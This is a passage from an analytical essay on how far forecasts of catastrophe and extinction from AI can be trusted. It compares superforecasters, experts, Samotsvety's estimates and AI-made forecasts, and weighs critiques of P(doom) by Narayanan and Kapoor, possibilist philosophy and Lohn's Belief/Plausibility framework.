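The superforecasters were recruited for forecasting skill and the experts for knowledge of AI, so comparing the two groups doesn't separate the effects of skill and knowledge. It would help to find people with both. Samotsvety is a forecasting team with strong results in public competitions, and several of its members have studied AI risk closely. An earlier Samotsvety estimate, quoted in a comment on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, assuming no other catastrophe came first. That is about twelve times the tournament superforecasters' 2.13% for an AI catastrophe, although people could survive a takeover.

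In October 2024, Samotsvety (2024) published forecasts for many disasters, each defined as causing more than a million direct deaths in any one year of the next ten.

| Cause of the deaths | Probability |
|---|---|
| War | 23% |
| Natural pandemic | 22% |
| AI | 10% |
| Biological weapons | 2.2% |
| Volcanoes | 1% |
| Asteroid impact | 0.02% |
| Alien invasion | 0.00014% |

These forecasters were willing to give very low probabilities to horrible events. In the tournament, people who worried more about AI also worried more about asteroids, but Samotsvety put the risk from AI at 500 times the risk from asteroids. This suggests that a high estimate of AI risk needn't come from a general habit of overestimating disasters, and that skilled forecasters don't always give low estimates.

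The six answers behind the 10% varied widely. They were 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%, and one member of the team admitted wavering between 0.2% and 20%. The forecaster who answered 40% gave a 40% chance of superintelligent AI within ten years, a 70% chance of a million deaths if it arrives, and a 20% chance if it doesn't. Those numbers give 40% (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2), but they include deaths in wars fought with AI, which many people would attribute to war rather than to AI.

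The panel's catastrophe also requires about 800 times as many deaths as this event. We can very crudely estimate the panel superforecasters' probability of a million deaths by drawing a straight line, on logarithmic scales, between their 70% for the mild disaster and their 0.88% for the catastrophe. This gives about 5% by 2050. Samotsvety's 10% by 2034 is higher, but by much less than a factor of twelve.

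These forecasters also weren't a random sample, because they had joined a team whose members talk to each other and share an interest in catastrophic risk. Their agreement that AI is dangerous may partly reflect who joined. They also had less evidence to work with for AI than for natural disasters. For volcanoes, they began with 1.5% to 5% a decade and lowered that to 0.2% to 2% after working through the sizes and frequencies of past eruptions. AI has no comparable record that could have led them to lower their first estimates.

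### Experts who know the safety arguments

Knowledge can also vary within a single profession. In 2025, Severin Field published a survey that asked 111 AI experts how well they knew the main ideas in AI safety and how worried they were. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, an idea the collaboration's concerned group relied on heavily. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Since all of them worked on AI, a general lack of technical knowledge is unlikely to explain the difference.

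This fits the missing-information explanation, since some experts could be calm only because they haven't met the arguments. It would also fit if worry came first, because people already frightened of AI are more likely to read about AI safety than people who find the subject silly. Field questioned people only once, so the survey can't show which came first. Experts with strong opinions about safety may also have been more willing to respond.

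The collaboration is better evidence on whether familiarity with the arguments produces concern, because its organisers gave sceptics the reading. The sceptics learned the arguments well enough to repeat most of them, but their median estimate barely changed. They had been picked for their scepticism, though, and the experts in Field's survey who had never heard of instrumental convergence might react differently.

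### Forecasts made by AI

The Automatic AI Risks Outlook comes closest to offering a forecaster that feels no fear, which would be useful here. In this project, involving Tetlock, AI systems forecast how likely AI is to cause disasters of various sizes, from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the death of 10% of the world's population. Harford reports that the systems put the chance of the largest disaster below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. They put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 at 8.5%.

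These figures don't favour either side. The panel's superforecasters gave 0.1% and 0.88% for the two dates, and its experts gave 0.3% and 2%, so both groups' forecasts are also below Harford's limits. At most, the AI forecasts count against people like Hubinger, whose estimates are far higher than the panel's.

AI forecasts aren't independent evidence either, because AI systems learn from human writing. That writing includes frightening stories about AI, sceptical replies to them, and quite possibly the published forecasts of experts and superforecasters. If dread has raised the estimates in that writing, an AI system could repeat them without feeling dread itself.

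AI systems' skill on this kind of question is also unproven. According to Astral Codex Ten, they now match or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment objects to some of the claims about AI overtaking superforecasters, though it has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions. But even if AI systems have caught up on elections and prices, nobody has shown that they can forecast decades ahead. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested them on conditional questions (how likely one event is if another happens), they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones, though that test was about a year earlier and used older models.

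Like human forecasters, they also tend to underestimate AI. Astral Codex Ten reports that the best human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of mathematics' Millennium Problems in 2026, and counts this among their failures. The blog's author asked staff at the institute what would happen if someone told an AI forecaster to think like a person who expects very rapid progress. The staff replied that this doesn't work, because the forecaster raises its estimates on every question about AI without really working out what such a world would be like.

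The project's forecasts of smaller disasters may be more useful than its forecasts of catastrophe. Losses of a billion pounds or a thousand lives could happen within a few years, which would let researchers check whether the forecasts were too high or too low. Harford thinks we might also learn something about the larger risks from such losses. How much we learn depends on whether big AI disasters are just larger versions of small ones, which is one of the things experts and superforecasters disagree about.

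## Whether extinction probabilities can bear this weight

Comparing 3% with 0.38% assumes that both figures measure something. If nobody has a sound way to estimate the chance that AI will kill everyone, the gap may be a difference between two sets of guesses, and the lower guess can't show that the higher one is exaggerated. Even some people who worry about extinction concede that the numbers are unreliable. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) quotes Geoffrey Hinton as calling a 10% chance of doom "not unreasonable" and adding that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

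### No past cases and no model

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), two Princeton researchers, make the fullest version of this objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They republished the essay in October 2026 with a preface saying that the newer estimates are no more rigorous. They object to governments relying on extinction forecasts, because a government that restricts people's freedom owes those people reasons they can check. So they ask how a forecaster could convince someone who doubts the estimate. They do not object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's panel.

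One way to estimate a probability is to count past cases. This works well for car insurers, whose estimates might change by about 20% if they used a different set of past accidents. In politics it is harder to choose which cases to count. Tetlock has pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a state leaving an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor think that we can't use any of these to judge whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. This would rule out both the concerned group's comparison with large mammals and the sceptics' appeal to a history of slow change. But they accept that forecasting AI differs from ordinary forecasting only in degree, so past cases could still be weak evidence.

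Another way is to calculate from a theory, which works for asteroids. Researchers have data on thousands of small impacts and know roughly how frequency falls with size, so they can estimate how often very large ones occur. They can also use data from nuclear tests to work out how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky long enough to ruin farming worldwide. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and government. Some people estimate when AGI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain, but that assumption is shaky and has no bearing on whether people would lose control.

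Without past cases or a theory, a forecaster can only ask us to trust their judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor call the results "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put extinction at 12% or more and another quarter at 0.25% or less. The written reasons contained speculation, such as an AI system that accidentally kills everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster, but no quantitative model of what happens once powerful AI exists. The consistency of a forecaster's numbers doesn't help much either. *Not Even Wrong*, from the Cosmos Institute, explains that the theory of subjective probability requires only that a person's beliefs fit together. Giving extinction 3% and survival 97% meets that requirement, and so does giving them 0.38% and 99.62%.

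### Track records and rare events

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that a good overall record is little reason to trust one forecaster over another on rare events. Forecaster F always states the true probability of an event. Forecaster G does the same but never goes below 1%, so G gives 1% to events with a one-in-a-million chance. They answer separate sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%. F would have a 95% chance of outscoring G only if each made about a trillion forecasts under the squared-error rule, or about a hundred million under a logarithmic rule, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily.

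These numbers are so large partly because F and G answer different questions, so luck outweighs the small difference in skill. If they answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough under either rule. If every question concerned an event with a true chance below 1%, about 1,000 might be enough. That is still far more than the tournament's 38 resolved questions, but researchers could conceivably run such a contest.

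It would show who handles small probabilities well, but not necessarily who understands AI. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine someone with an excellent record of forecasting elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. We would be right to ignore this, because skill at forecasting elections gives us no reason to expect skill at predicting alien landings.

### Reasons to expect inflated estimates

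Narayanan and Kapoor suspect estimates of AI risk are too high. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and colleagues then reinforce that belief. Among people who work on AI safety, a high estimate can signal commitment to the cause. Narayanan and Kapoor also think worry about extinction draws people into forecasting. This last point applies less to the tournament's superforecasters, few of whom had attended an effective altruism meetup.

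They also blame scoring, but it does little to explain the 3%. The logarithmic rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to an event that then happens, so a forecaster who is unsure has a reason to choose a figure near the top of their range. But the squared-error rule has no such penalty, and for questions about 2100 the organisers rewarded people for predicting one another's forecasts.

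The tournament's published medians may now influence later forecasts. People with little evidence may start from a well-known number and adjust it slightly. This could be one reason the superforecasters' median for an AI catastrophe by 2100 barely changed between 2022 and 2026.

Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher who has written a book on prediction, draws a similar conclusion from the spread of the estimates. The Irish Times quotes her as writing that "predictions are all over the place because we are clueless". One group could know something that the others wrongly reject, so the spread doesn't prove that everyone is clueless, but it does mean an outsider shouldn't accept a number merely because an expert gave it. Véliz adds that predictions are "wishful", meaning that what we want affects what we expect. If she is right, horror at extinction could push an estimate down as easily as up.

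Véliz nonetheless thinks the superforecasters are probably nearer the truth. Narayanan and Kapoor also favor the superforecasters if they have to choose, because earlier research found that trained forecasters do better than domain experts. But that research covered questions whose answers became known, and their own example of elections and aliens is a reason not to extend it to extinction. The experts did better on the tournament's AI questions that have resolved. Preferring the superforecasters may be sensible, but it doesn't follow from the argument that nobody can estimate this risk.

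### Possibilism as a response to ignorance

Some philosophers think that when probabilities have no decent support, we should reason from possibilities instead. Betz (2010), in *What's the worst case?*, builds on the economist Frank Knight's distinction between knowing what will happen, knowing only the probabilities, and knowing only what could happen. Betz argues that we often can't make reliable probabilistic predictions about the climate, so scientists need a method for deciding what the worst case is.

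Betz (2016), in *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making*, separates scenarios that researchers have shown to be consistent with existing knowledge from those they have shown to be false. A large asteroid strike is consistent with what we know. The self-replicating nanobots that one tournament team imagined probably belong in neither group. This sorting matters a great deal under a rule such as choosing the option with the least bad worst case, because a single far-fetched scenario can then reverse the decision. Betz cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who thinks where we draw the line between possible and impossible affects a decision as much as the rule we apply.

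Climate scientists and philosophers have argued about this for years. Researchers often run several climate models and treat agreement among them as a sign that a prediction is probable. Katzav (2025), in *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science*, objects that the models share assumptions, so they may all be wrong together. Around 2010, for example, leading models could simulate a collapse of the Atlantic's main system of currents this century only if researchers added about ten times the fresh water that seems to have caused past collapses. Scientists knew this was a serious flaw but couldn't calculate how much it distorted the models' predictions.

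Corey Dethier, another philosopher, replies that a simplified model can still be reliable, and that critics need specific reasons to distrust each one. Katzav answers that the problem is not simplification but that scientists have to rely mainly on the models themselves to judge how well a model's past successes support its predictions. Forecasts of human extinction from AI have a similar weakness. Forecasters who agree may have read the same arguments, and nobody knows how well their success in predicting exam scores supports their estimates of extinction.

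Katzav also explains how a low probability can hide ignorance. Supervolcanoes erupt rarely, and the record of past eruptions justifies a low probability for this century. Scientists know much less about whether Antarctica's ice cliffs will collapse and substantially raise sea levels by 2100, because the evidence is thin and conflicting. Giving both events the same low probability would conceal this difference. Similarly, the 0.38% probability of extinction from AI looks as well supported as a similar figure for a natural disaster, but no record of past events supports it.

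Furedi complained that anything can go wrong, so possibilists end up worrying about everything. To avoid this problem, Katzav counts something as possible only if we don't know it to be false and it fits a roughly accurate account of how things work in the relevant field. A six-year-old may know nothing that rules out a young neighbour hacking an offline computer game while the computer is switched off, but that ignorance is no reason to take the idea seriously. To pass Katzav's test, someone worried about AI would have to describe how systems, companies and governments roughly like the real ones could cause extinction, not just say that nobody can rule it out.

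Strictly speaking, neither philosopher's approach leads to an answer of 3%. A possibilist would say whether extinction deserves to be taken seriously and leave the percentage blank. Possibilities also combine differently from probabilities. If ten scenarios each have a 0.3% chance and no two can happen together, the chance that one of them happens is 3%. In the formal theory of possibility, the possibility of "A or B" is the larger of their two possibilities, so adding scenarios that are no more possible than the first doesn't increase it. An expert who reaches 3% by adding up routes to extinction is using probabilities, perhaps badly. But the tournament required every participant, including any possibilists, to give a percentage, and participants may have disagreed about what it should express.

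### From Belief to Plausibility

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes replacing the single probability with a range. For example, if you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, any of the hidden sides might also have a star. Your chance of rolling a star is therefore somewhere between one in six and four in six, and someone who asks about it could be asking several different questions.

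| Question | How to answer it | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How strongly does the evidence support a star? (Belief) | Count only the star you have seen | 1/6 |
| How likely is a star? (probability) | Assume the hidden sides are like the visible ones | 1/3 |
| How far could a star still be possible? (Plausibility) | Count every side that isn't known to be blank | 4/6 |

Belief is the strength of the evidence for something, and Plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence against it. The gap between them is ignorance, here about the three hidden sides. The probability depends on an assumption about those sides. If each had a 50% chance of carrying a star, the probability would be 5/12 instead of 1/3.

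A single probability doesn't show whether the rest of an expert's answer is ignorance or evidence against a catastrophe. Suppose two experts with independent evidence say they are 15% and 20% confident of a catastrophe. If the rest of each answer is ignorance, with no evidence against a catastrophe, Lohn calculates a combined Belief of 32%. If the rest is evidence that there will be no catastrophe, the experts' reassuring evidence reinforces each other's, and the combined figure is about 4% under one standard rule.

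Now suppose that two people have seen the same three sides of the die and are each asked for the chance of a star. One doesn't want to claim more than the evidence shows, and says 1/6. The other is thinking about the hidden sides, and says 4/6. Their odds are 1 to 5 and 2 to 1, a tenfold difference, although they agree about all the evidence.

The tournament's gap could have arisen in this way. Both groups could have assigned 0.38% to the evidence for extinction, 97% to the evidence against it, and the remaining 2.62% to ignorance. Superforecasters may then have reported only the support for extinction, 0.38%, while experts included the ignorance as well and reported 3%. The experts' higher figure would look like the result of dread but would come from reading the question differently. Neither study tested this hypothesis.

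Researchers could test the hypothesis by asking for the chance of every outcome. Hidden sides count towards the Plausibility of both a star and a blank, so the two Plausibilities add up to 150% (4/6 + 5/6), while the two Beliefs add up to only 50% (1/6 + 2/6). In the collaboration's questions about the next thousand years, the concerned group's medians added up to 99% and the sceptics' to about 110%. If the concerned group had been reporting Plausibility and the sceptics Belief, we would expect the concerned total to be well above 100% and the sceptical total well below it. This is only weak evidence against the hypothesis, because separate medians needn't add up to 100%, and participants may have adjusted their answers to make them add up to 100%.

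Lohn suggests another way people could agree about part of the evidence. At the start of the collaboration, the concerned group's estimate of 25% was 250 times the sceptics' 0.1%. Both groups could have had the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.05%, while the sceptics put the evidence against it at 49.95% and the concerned group put it at only 0.15%. Dividing the evidence for catastrophe by the total evidence for and against it then gives 0.1% for the sceptics and 25% for the concerned group. The groups would then disagree about the case against catastrophe and how much is unknown. Lohn doesn't claim that this happened, and thinks the groups' arguments suggest that they also disagreed about the case for catastrophe.

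Lohn admits that Belief and Plausibility are still "attempts to quantify the unknowable", and says they can't always serve as lower and upper limits on a probability. Katzav would object to using them as limits at all, since that brings back the probabilities possibilists wanted to avoid. A high Plausibility may mean only that we know very little, but a frightened reader could take it as a forecast.

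### The case for giving numbers anyway

Ezra Karger defended explicit numbers in his 2024 interview with Luisa Rodriguez. Politicians who hold hearings on AI risk already assume that the risk is large enough to matter, he argued, but they rarely say how large. Publishing both groups' estimates lets everyone compare their own view with them. Karger granted that both groups may be wrong, and that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains", but he found the numbers useful because they show where people disagree.

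He compares this to the surveys that have tracked economists' expectations of inflation since the 1960s. The comparison works better for recording opinions than for assessing accuracy, because inflation forecasters can check their predictions against figures that governments publish regularly.

Forecasting a number can also distract people from a better question. Harford retells a story about a mainframe maker that carefully forecast world demand for computing power. The company gave little thought to whether people would want that power in mainframes, laptops or game consoles, so it would not have known what to build even if its forecast had been perfect.

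However, a decision still implies a probability when nobody states one. Suppose a safety rule would cost £1 billion and would certainly prevent a £1 trillion disaster. Someone who rejects the rule purely to save money is acting as though the chance of disaster is below 1 in 1,000. Stating that probability at least lets other people challenge it. Hickman (2024), an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, argues in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, that probabilities for rare or unique events can be useful for policy.

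But a decision shows only that someone's probability is above or below some threshold. A person who rejects the rule might put the chance at 1 in 2,000 or one in a billion. So although everyone acts on implicit probabilities, this doesn't show that anyone has a good one.

Narayanan and Kapoor make such judgements themselves. When Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her 15% estimate as optimistic, they replied that it was about a thousand times too high for that label, which implies a cut-off near 0.015%. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the danger. Aryeh Englander, a reader commenting on AI Snake Oil, asked how they could be confident of this if the risk is so uncertain. They recommend policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and Englander added that the policies should also do some good if the risk is high.

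### What remains of the charge of possibilism

To say that the experts exaggerated, we need to compare their estimate with something. The superforecasters' 0.38% is the obvious comparison, but it isn't well founded if no extinction probability is. Narayanan and Kapoor say that even the superforecasters' numbers may be vast overestimates. By the same reasoning, those numbers could be vast underestimates. Narayanan and Kapoor set that possibility aside because they think the burden of proof lies with people who want to restrict AI. That rule may be fair in politics, but it isn't evidence about how dangerous AI is.

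AI has killed few people so far, but that doesn't make a low estimate of extinction risk the neutral starting point. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal points out that extrapolating from past deaths would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but that this trend would describe current AI, while people are worried about future systems. A critic who thinks all these numbers are meaningless therefore can't also claim that 3% is too high.

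The critic can still claim that dread raised the experts' estimates. That is a claim about how people think, so researchers could test it without knowing the true risk, by checking whether changing an accident's death toll changes how likely people think the accident is. The patterns in the existing forecasts also remain useful. Narayanan and Kapoor say the forecasts mostly reflect how much different samples of people "fret about AI", but fretting alone doesn't easily explain why the AI experts' median estimate was 150 times higher for 2100 than for 2030, or why the concerned group thought AI was much more likely to cause extinction on its own initiative than through human misuse.

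The missing-information explanation is also weaker without a sound estimate of the risk. The experts may well have known more about how fast AI would improve, and their scores on the resolved questions are some evidence that they did, but we can't check whether that knowledge brought their 3% any closer to the truth.
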